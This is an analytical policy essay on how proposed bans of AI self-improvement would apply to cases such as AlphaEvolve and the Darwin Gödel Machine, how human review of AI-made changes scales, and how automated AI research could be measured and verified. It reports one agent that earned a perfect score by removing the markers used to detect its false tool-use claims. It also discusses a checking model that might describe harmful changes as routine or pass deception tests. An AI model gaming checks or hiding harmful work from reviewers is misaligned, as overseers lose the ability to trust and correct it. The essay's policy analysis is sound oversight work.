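People have automated the design of AI models for a decade. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained a neural network to propose designs for other neural networks. Their software trained a model from each proposal, measured how well it worked and used the score to improve the next proposal. In one experiment the network proposed 12,800 designs. Another team at Google later got similar results from an evolutionary search, in which a short handwritten program makes random changes to the best designs so far and keeps the ones that work.

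*A Narrow Path* forbids the network that proposes designs from considerably improving other found systems, because the network is itself a found system. It allows the evolutionary program to do so because that program is handwritten. Both methods could arrive at the same design, and an inspector who saw only the finished model could not tell which one had produced it.

If a search program counts as an AI system, the Beijing rule restricts it, oddly, because it has so little ability of its own. Almost any useful model it finds will be more capable, so it is creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" and needs both human approval and human assistance. Researchers who choose which designs to train at full size would probably satisfy this condition. The Global Call's example does not apply, because the search program itself never improves.

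AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced on 14 May 2025, combines this kind of search with a language model. A person supplies a program to improve and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, and the scoring software tests them. The best versions go into a database that the models draw on when proposing further changes, and nobody has to read the intermediate versions.

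Google DeepMind reported several results:

- AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.
- It made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, and so cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- It simplified a circuit for an upcoming Google AI chip.
- It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969.

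The kernel is the result that matters most for a ban. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it sped up the training of its own successors, although a saving of 1% is far from an intelligence explosion. Principle 22 probably does not apply, because Google DeepMind designed AlphaEvolve to find algorithms of every kind, and so small a saving is little sign of "rapidly increasing quality". The Global Call's example would not apply unless a successor counts as the same system. Whether *A Narrow Path* forbids the work depends on whether 1% is considerable and whether faster training improves a model at all.

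### Designing chips

AlphaEvolve's work on the circuit would be lawful under almost any reading of the five texts. A chip is not an AI system, so an AI that designs one is not improving itself or creating a new AI system. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that his group's rule did not cover chip design. Khanna's agency would regulate advanced chips, but under a different power from its ban on self-improving models.

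The agreement comes from the rules' wording, not from a shared judgment that the work is safe. Each rule is about AI systems improving AI systems, a phrase that does not include hardware. A legislator who wants to cover chips has to name them, as ControlAI did in its British bill.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffolding

Jenny Zhang and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI, published the Darwin Gödel Machine on 29 May 2025. The name refers to an older idea by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was useful. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

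The system began with a simple coding agent, a language model with scaffolding for reading and editing files. In each round, the software picked an agent from an archive. The agent looked at records of tasks it had failed, proposed a change to its own scaffolding and wrote the new code. The software then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. Keeping the weaker versions mattered because some later led to better ones.

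After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems from SWE-bench, a standard programming test, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and a way to compare several solutions before choosing one. The underlying language model did not change. One full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

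Principle 22 fits this case best, because the researchers designed the system to improve itself repeatedly. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every version, which are reasonable controls for an experiment of this size. The Global Call's example also fits well. The system improved itself, and a rise from 20% to 50% is significant on any ordinary reading, so the experiment needed authorisation, which the researchers gave by starting the run.

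The Beijing rule is stricter because it also requires human assistance. The researchers built the original agent and chose the tests, but they did not contribute to the changes once the run began. If assistance means taking part in the improvement, the system was able to improve without it.

*A Narrow Path* was meant to cover dangerous self-improvement, but it is unclear whether it forbids this case. A found system wrote the changes, but it changed ordinary code rather than weights. ControlAI's 2025 wording could cover scaffolding written by an AI, but it forbids AI systems from improving "other" AI systems, and this agent was improving itself. ControlAI could argue that each new version is another system. The wording "itself or any other AI system" would be simpler, and it is clearly what Miotti meant when he warned about both.

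Khanna's bill would probably forbid the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, which is recursive and automatic. A defence lawyer could argue that the bill bans self-improving "models" and that the model in this experiment stayed the same. Enforcement would also be uncertain. According to Stan, the new agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. None of them ran the experiment, although its SWE-bench run used an Anthropic model.

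### A whole research project

In the last case, an AI system chooses an idea, designs the experiments, writes the code, trains a new model and decides whether that model is better. The new model is at least as capable as the system that built it. Nobody takes part after the manager's initial agreement.

The Beijing scientists forbid this because no one assisted, even though the manager agreed. *A Narrow Path* forbids it too, and the word "considerably" makes no difference here because the AI system did everything. Principle 22 lets the company go ahead under strict controls, provided that a system built to run such projects counts as one designed to improve itself recursively.

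The Global Call's example does not clearly cover successors, so the company could argue that it needs no authorisation for the most fully automated project of the seven, even though it does need authorisation for an agent that rewrites a few of its own tools. Khanna's bill probably forbids the project, although one successor may not be enough to make the process recursive. Turing Post would count the process as recursive only if the improvement made the next round of research more effective, which nobody could know until the new model had started work.

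### What a person approves

Most of the contested cases depend on human approval. The Beijing rule and the Global Call's example both make an exception for it, and Khanna's ban ends for an activity once safeguards exist and the agency approves it. None of these texts makes clear how much work a single approval may cover.

A company could require a person to approve each change to its code, data or scaffolding. This is the strictest arrangement and the closest to how careful software teams have traditionally worked. The reviewer has a chance to stop a harmful change before it takes effect, but may not notice the combined effect of changes reviewed one at a time.

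Alternatively, a person could approve each training run. This requires far fewer decisions, and the approver can look at the whole plan, ask for tests of the previous model and set conditions. It works well for large, expensive runs but badly for a search like Zoph and Le's, which involved thousands of small ones, so a drafter would need to set a minimum size. This requirement would also not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved without any training run.

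The loosest arrangement is to approve a whole programme. A board might agree that AI agents can work on training methods for six months within a fixed budget. The directors then approve a purpose, but cannot know what the agents will do. Zhang and colleagues saw this on a small scale in a separate experiment, when they asked their system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' software used to detect the false claims. The researchers had approved the experiment but not that solution, and they found it because they had kept complete records.

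The verdicts depend on whether approval covers a whole programme or each change. If approval of a programme is enough, the Global Call's example permits everything in the table once a board has given it. If each change needs approval, the example forbids the Darwin Gödel Machine as Zhang and colleagues ran it. The Beijing rule would still prevent a company from handing over a whole programme, because it also requires human assistance. Khanna's agency would have to approve "the activity", which suggests a project or a type of work, since no federal agency could read every change at every laboratory.

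ControlAI's proposed rule against AI systems escaping from their computer environment would let the regulator forbid unsafe access to outside networks "even with authorisation". If a ban on self-improvement included the same phrase, a company could not use its own approvals as a complete defence.

### How many reviewers a company would need

Suppose a company's agents propose 2,000 changes a day and a person needs 15 minutes to understand each one. Reviewing a day's changes takes 500 hours, so the company needs about 63 reviewers, each working eight hours without a break.

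A large AI company could afford that, but it would have more trouble if the agents made ten times as many changes. It would then need 625 reviewers, all skilled enough to judge a frontier model's work. If it kept its original 63, they would have a minute and a half for each change.

The 15-minute figure is also generous to the company, because it assumes that a reviewer can judge each change separately. Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause a fault together, and 2,000 changes make almost two million possible pairs. Automated tests can catch some of these faults, but there are too many pairs for any team of people to check by reading.

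The company might review a random 5% of the changes, which would take only about three people. Suppose two of each day's 2,000 changes are harmful and a reviewer always recognises a harmful one. Each day's sample would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one of them. Over ten working days the chance rises to 64%, so the company would probably learn within a month that something was wrong. By then its agents would have put most of the harmful changes into use. Sampling is a good way to discover a problem, but it is not approval in the sense the Beijing scientists intended, because nobody has approved the other 95%.

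Approving training runs would take far fewer people. If the company started a major run every three months, one committee could approve them all by meeting four times a year. But each decision would cover about 180,000 changes, and the committee would rely on tests of the finished software and on reports from people or AI systems that had looked at parts of it.

The bill that the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes would let federal evaluators ask for estimates of how much work was completed without human review. But a company that spent a minute and a half reviewing each change could truthfully report that it had reviewed everything, so the evaluators would also have to ask how long reviewers spent and how often they rejected a change.

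### When the reviewer relies on another AI

The obvious way to keep up is to have an AI system explain the changes. It could summarise each change in a paragraph, flag the risky ones and let a person approve the rest in a few seconds. Some of the work almost requires this. Turing Post describes how OpenAI's engineers are moving from Triton, a programming tool that settles many details of a chip's work automatically, to Gluon, which leaves more of those details to the programmer. The programmer is increasingly an AI model. The resulting code can be faster, but it gives a person more decisions to check.

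A person who reads only the summary of a change has not reviewed the change itself. Suppose an AI checker misses one harmful change in ten, and a person working alone misses half. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful change in twenty gets past both. If the person just trusts the checker, one in ten gets through, the same as with no human review.

The result would be worse if the model that wrote the change also checked it. It could overlook its own mistakes or, if it had picked up an unwanted goal in training, describe a harmful change as routine. A different model from the same company would be better but may share the weakness, because developers often train their models on similar data. The Beijing red line on deception is meant to help with this problem, but it depends on tests that a deceptive model might pass.

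The company could make AI-assisted approval more than a formality by using an older model that it understands better as the checker, and by having people examine some changes in full without seeing the summary. It could also plant faulty changes to see how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 80 out of 100, the company would have a fair estimate of how well they detect faults of that kind, but not of kinds nobody thought to plant. Turing Post adds checks on the results: measuring the effect on the whole system, keeping some test data hidden from the AI that does the research, and watching for attempts to manipulate the scores.

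None of the five texts requires any of this. "Explicit" approval has to be definite, but the person giving it need not understand the change. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a LessWrong essay that proposes restricting AI that can change its own behaviour without a person in the training process, argues that a human step gives someone a chance to use judgment about what people care about. On that reasoning, approval should count only if the approver knew what the change was for, had time to examine it and was free to refuse. A drafter could write those three conditions into the law. A company that could not meet them for 20,000 changes a day would have to make fewer changes or seek approval for something larger and easier to understand.

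### "Able to", "itself" and "significantly"

Apart from approval, three choices of wording affect the verdicts most. One is whether the rule covers what a system is able to do or only what it does. The same model may help the engineer in the first case and run the whole project in the last, so under a rule about ability, the lenient verdicts on the engineer hold only if something prevents the model from running the whole project. Even the general definition in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is closer to a rule about ability, since it describes red lines on behaviours as limits on "what the AI systems can do".

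The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why ability is hard to measure. The model solved 20% of the SWE-bench problems with its original scaffolding and 50% with the scaffolding that its agents wrote. A regulator who had tested it at the start would have greatly underestimated its ability. A capability ban therefore has to specify which scaffolding the examiners will use and require new tests when the scaffolding improves. A ban on an activity avoids this difficulty, but the regulator has to detect the activity while the company is doing it.

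A rule against an AI system improving "itself" may let a company use two models that improve each other indefinitely, because neither improves itself. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out that two systems that cannot improve themselves can together form one that does. A rule against improving "any AI system" would forbid this arrangement, but it would also cover the small grader, the search program and the smaller model that learns from a larger one.

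The Beijing scientists chose a reasonable middle course by including the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities". That wording would cover the two models if they were about equally capable and if improving an existing system counted as creating a new one. A drafter could remove the doubt by treating AI systems that contribute to one another's development as a single system. The company would then have to keep records of which model had worked on which.

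The words "significantly" and "considerably" exempt trivial help, and some such exemption is unavoidable. But the size of an improvement depends on where it is measured. AlphaEvolve made one kernel 23% faster, which is a large gain for a kernel engineer, but it cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which a court might dismiss as minor. Small gains also accumulate, and 69 successive cuts of 1% would halve the training time. A rule that judges each improvement separately would permit all 69, so the law needs to limit the total gain over a fixed period.

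It may be better to set different limits for different kinds of work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them through careful analysis. The threshold for work on kernels could then be looser than the one for grading a successor's behaviour. The government would give companies incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications of AI, or into research that makes further automation safer, rather than making it an offence to cross a threshold. A mistaken threshold would do less damage this way than in a criminal law, but a company could carry on with automated research if it expected to gain more from it than the government offered.

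## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

A law that allows automated research up to a threshold needs a measure of how much AI research is automated. AI companies publish some figures that could be used, and in 2026 outside evaluators began to check them. The figures measure different things, so a company can be over the limit on one and well under it on another.

The broadest review of the evidence is a paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit either company to its recommendations.

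### Two figures from Anthropic

Chan and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic collected on its own use of AI. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

Suppose a law forbids AI to do more than half of a company's AI research. If the law measures the share of code written by AI, Anthropic had passed the limit by May 2026. If it measures the share of work AI does with little supervision, Anthropic had reached about 25% by August. It is hard to predict when that share would pass 50%. If it kept growing by five percentage points a month, it would do so in January 2027, but if it kept doubling about every month, it would have done so in September 2026.

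The two measures can also rank companies differently. Engineers at one company might specify every change, have AI write 90% of the code, and then read all of it themselves. At another, AI agents might choose and run 60% of the experiments, using software that people wrote years ago. The first company would exceed a 50% limit on AI-written code and the second would not, even though the second is much closer to what the campaigners fear.

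Code is easier to count than unsupervised work. Measuring unsupervised work requires deciding what a unit of work is, whether a day spent fixing a data file counts as much as a day spent on a new training method, and how little supervision is "high-level". A company that wanted to stay under a limit could split one long project into ten short ones and have a person approve each.

OpenAI and Google have described their use of AI in terms too vague to define a threshold. OpenAI reported that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google reported that almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation involves AI "to different degrees".

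### Tests of research skill

A capability ban requires a measure of what a model can do, regardless of how the company uses it. Developers and evaluators therefore give models scored research tasks. In one test, models try to reproduce published results. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to full marks fifteen months later. Once every new model gets close to full marks on a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which model is better at research.

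In another test, which Anthropic runs internally, Claude has to make training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about three times, according to The Decoder. The task is closer to real AI research, but its goal is fixed and a computer can score the result.

Chan and colleagues also describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though they caution that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

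Models that score well on tests do not always do useful work. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general ability. But a test can also underestimate a model if the examiners give the model poor scaffolding, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. A regulator who relied on one score could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's ability.

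### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures a model's "time horizon" by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. Anthropic says AI can "reliably" complete tasks of this length, which overstates a 50% success rate.

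According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. METR then found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best-known chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Longer tests would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each task to find out how long it takes.

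Chan and colleagues base their forecast on this measure. They write that the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI could complete projects that take a person several months by mid-2028. They call the extrapolation tentative, and the result depends heavily on the doubling rate. If the horizon is 16 hours in mid-2026, by mid-2028 it would reach about one month of full-time work if it doubled every seven months, about six months if it doubled every four months (the rate Anthropic reports), and about two years if it doubled every three months.

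A model's time horizon does not show whether a company has automated any of its research. A model with a horizon of several months might go unused, while a company with a weaker model might split its research into short tasks and automate nearly all of them. Time horizons therefore work better as an early-warning threshold than as a limit on automated research.

### What staff gain from AI, and what companies spend on it

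Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Coding is only part of the job, so this does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculated that coding agents had still more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. In a simple model where each 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of 1%, eight times as much code doubles research output, because the cube root of eight is two.

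Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the opposite guess, that engineers could have AI write 90% of their code and still be less than twice as productive. Counting lines can't settle the disagreement because, as the post argued, AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

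Staff can also estimate how much they gain from AI. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI had made their work three times faster, but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable. METR saw reasons to doubt even the lower figures. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to do all of it.

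Controlled trials, in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it, are normally more reliable, but METR (2026) concluded in February that its latest one no longer gave reliable results. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured gain from AI too low. Some who did take part used several agents at once, so METR could not tell how long they had spent on each task.

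Even an exact productivity figure would not show how much faster AI improves, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and puts the required gain at around fivefold. If experts disagree this much, a legal limit on staff productivity could stop harmless work or take effect far too late.

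Spending is easier to audit. A regulator could compare what a company spends on running AI agents for research with what it pays its researchers. If a company spent $200,000 a year on agents for each researcher in 2025 and $2 million in 2026, it has probably given the agents much more to do. But Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, so a company could hand over more of its research every year while spending less on agents. The regulator would also need to separate spending on the computing power that runs the agents from spending on the computing power that runs their experiments.

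Computing power can be used to estimate how large an automated research workforce could become. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A model uses about 5 × 10^5 tokens on research that takes a person a working day, so this capacity could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a range of two million to 200 million. The estimate assumes AI that is as good as an expert and as cheap to run as present systems. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all that capacity for research.

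### How fast the models improve

A regulator could measure the results of the research rather than who does it. In an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked at the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

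The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On the central estimate, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

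The pace of progress alone does not show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering. At that time Anthropic's most capable model could handle tasks of only a few minutes. A limit triggered by a doubling of pace would have taken effect because of an advance made by people.

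An outsider could not have repeated METR's work from public information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the models Anthropic had not released.

Readers have to take much of METR's argument on trust. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's finding is still better evidence than a company's statement about itself, because METR saw the private data and was free to publish its overall conclusions. But a court would probably want more evidence before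 punishing a company for exceeding a limit.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written thresholds for AI research into their safety frameworks. In 2025 Anthropic split its threshold into two levels. A model could reach the lower level by fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one by dramatically accelerating AI progress.

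The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July keeps a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. The second condition would exclude a case like the one in April 2024.

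In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, its central estimate was just below twofold, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

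No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A legal threshold would need a margin, such as requiring a company to stop once the plausible range includes the limit. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to stop in August.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic has said only, in its warning to investors, that it might soon cross that threshold.

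In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so crossing the line no longer obliges the company to stop. Semafor reports that the revised policy allows more flexible responses, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now relies on published risk reports and outside reviews, such as METR's.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. The High level requires stronger security. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it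 had specified adequate safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The lower level applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the higher when AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. At both levels, the framework calls for better protection against theft of the model's weights.

A doubling of pace could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold increase. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on the meaning of "substantially". If a government enforced each company's own threshold, the company with the highest threshold could automate the most.

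### What researchers think of thresholds

Interviews with AI researchers show why people who take the danger seriously may still object to a fixed limit. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in academia, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. They recruited ten through personal recommendations and professional contacts, so the sample may lean towards people who had already thought about the subject.

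The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. This is weaker than an absolute ban, but participants were still split on it. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the transcripts into the categories on their charts, including views on red lines, so the exact split deserves little weight, and the reasons participants gave are more useful.

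A forecasting researcher argued that more concrete red lines are further removed from the dangers they are meant to prevent. Anthropic's measurements support this. The share of code written by AI is concrete, but it is weak evidence of whether people still direct the research. A rule against losing control of the research would address the danger directly, but inspectors would have no number to check.

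Participants also disagreed about timing. One researcher at a frontier company thought AI might reach any near-term threshold, such as automating research, and that this might turn out to be "just like not that big of a deal". A former employee of such a company worried that early limits would obstruct useful work and late ones would be useless. Figures published since the interviews give some support to the worry about late limits, because the share of unsupervised work at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in five months, faster than most legislatures could revise a threshold.

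Another former employee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule leaves a company less room to argue for an exception, which matters when the company also supplies the measurements. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. They wanted companies to report how far their research was automated and to reveal more about the models they used internally.

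If companies kept their models internal, outsiders would find it harder to measure how much AI research is done by AI. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether this would happen, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that a company would not want to help its competitors.

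### Mandatory reports and resident inspectors

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the reports that companies now make voluntarily. They write that existing rules either do not adequately cover AI used in a company's own research or do not specify what the company must measure.

The required figures would include the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, since these could reveal the start of an intelligence explosion. Companies would also report how they supervise the AI systems that do research, how they decide to use them more widely, and what incidents occur. With both kinds of information, a regulator could see whether a company was handing more of its research to AI while reviewing less of it.

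Another figure, the division of research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, would help to estimate *r*, the return on research effort that decides whether automated research speeds up or fades. The paper's calculation shows how much depends on it. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ,

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The return *r* is λ/β. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so *E* grows in step with *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β).

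The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches the paper's tenfold speed-up after about 17 months. But the estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research have 90% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The researchers had to use the number of people publishing papers as a substitute for research labour, though company accounts would be a much better source.

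Reports can be wrong, so the paper also proposes that independent evaluators test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or that auditors or supervisors work inside the company. It compares this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, and with the office that supervises national banks. An inspector working at the company every day could check whether "high-level supervision" meant an hour's discussion or one click. They could also see the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report, without the company having to reveal it to competitors.

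The strictest duties would fall on companies whose AI research ability is at the frontier or above some threshold. A regulator would therefore need at least basic reports from a wider group of companies to know which ones to inspect.

The paper also asks governments to develop ways to pace automated research, such as a limit on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or a procedure for pausing particular research jobs in a data centre. It warns that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing down every company except a favoured one. Such favouritism would be easier to detect if inspectors applied a common measure to all companies and published their methods.

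## Verifying and enforcing a ban across rival countries

A government that stopped its own companies from automating AI research would want to know that rival governments had done the same. Enforcing a ban between them requires a declared rule, evidence of a breach, a body entitled to see that evidence, and a consequence. Suppose an American company lets its AI agents design a successor over a weekend. The Chinese government can complain only if a treaty forbids this. It can learn of the project only if the work leaves evidence and the company must show it to an outside body. The company has little reason to stop unless the penalty to it, or to the United States, would outweigh the value of the new model.

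### Which links each proposal supplies

MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts research into better AI methods whether people or AI systems do it, has the most detailed rules on evidence. *Article IX*, from a version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the checking between domestic agencies and an international one. Each country's agency would tell researchers which topics are off limits, punish violations and run a secure system for reporting forbidden methods that people discover by accident. The international agency could interview researchers, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and station auditors in high-risk organisations. It would send its reports to the treaty's Executive Council.

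| Proposal | Rule | Evidence | Who sees it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | No self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Registers of models and training runs; proof from developers | National regulators; an international auditor, not named, checks their rules | Loss of access to global markets |
| ControlAI | No AI improving other AI | Licence applications, chip tracking, customer checks | National regulators and a new international agency | Loss of licences, deletion of the system, prosecution |
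| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Left to negotiation | Audits, with procedures still to be written | A new body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | "Severe penalties", left to national law |
| If Anyone Builds It | No restricted research; exact topics left open | Interviews, tracking of researchers, resident auditors | A national agency, an international agency and the Executive Council | National penalties in proportion to the offence |

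Registers and licences do not show who or what designed a model. Most of the proposed penalties would also fall on companies, and only the loss of market access proposed by the Beijing scientists would punish a country. At Venice, the IDAIS scientists suggested that an international body could eventually set verification standards, which states would enforce on one another through incentives and penalties. They described the body as a first step and expected that states would have to go further.

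Punishing companies works only when their government wants to enforce the ban, because its police can then search the offices of a company that hides its work. If the government itself is behind the project, its own agency would be reporting on it, and other countries would have to rely on international inspectors or their own spies.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) offers a way to look for such gaps. It argues that any capacity to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. Governments therefore have to stop people from acquiring resources outside the regime, find any capacity already outside it, and prevent capacity inside it from escaping. The paper finds that existing proposals concentrate on preventing escapes and pay less attention to the other two tasks. For example, a licence lets a regulator supervise a data centre it knows about but does not help it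 find undeclared ones.

### Why a cap on training runs is easier to check

A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, and an inspector can work out what a site is capable of from the number and speed of its chips, without reading any code. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A site of this size therefore needs constant monitoring, while one with ten such chips would need more than three years to exceed the cap.

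AI-led research looks like ordinary office computing. An agent reads files, edits code, runs tests and writes a report, just as it does when a customer pays for work on a payroll program. Two data centres could run the same model and use the same amount of electricity while one served banks and the other designed the next model. To tell them apart, an inspector, possibly from a rival country, would have to read the agents' instructions and the code they produced, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

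An exception for human approval makes verification even harder, because a lawful project and an unlawful one could involve identical code and differ only in whether a person had approved it. MIRI's treaty avoids that problem, but its inspectors would still have to separate forbidden research from permitted work. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that harmless AI activities are difficult to distinguish from dangerous ones.

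*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with limits on research, without taking a position on which research to restrict. It identifies three features of frontier AI research that affect verification: researchers need compute to test their ideas, few people can advance the frontier, and AI will probably automate much of the research.

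The need for compute helps inspectors most. An agent can write a new training method on a small computer, but its developers have to test the method on many chips to learn whether it works at scale. A cap on training would therefore limit what a company could gain from forbidden research, even if inspectors never found the research.

The shortage of experts makes a ban easier to verify for now. A footnote to If Anyone Builds It cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large amount of compute. An agency could stay in touch with that many people, though monitoring their whereabouts would be a serious intrusion on scientists who had done nothing wrong. If a company's AI agents can do the research, tracking the experts would reveal much less, and inspectors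 would need the agents' logs instead.

The paper's suggested methods include whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. Whistleblowers are probably the most useful for this ban, since they could report sham approvals. If both sides trusted the software, an automated review could search a company's code for forbidden methods without a foreign inspector reading all of it. Sting operations, in which an undercover officer might offer a researcher forbidden work, suit a national police force much better than an international agency. All three methods work best when the government wants to catch the offender.

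### What inspectors could see under earlier treaties

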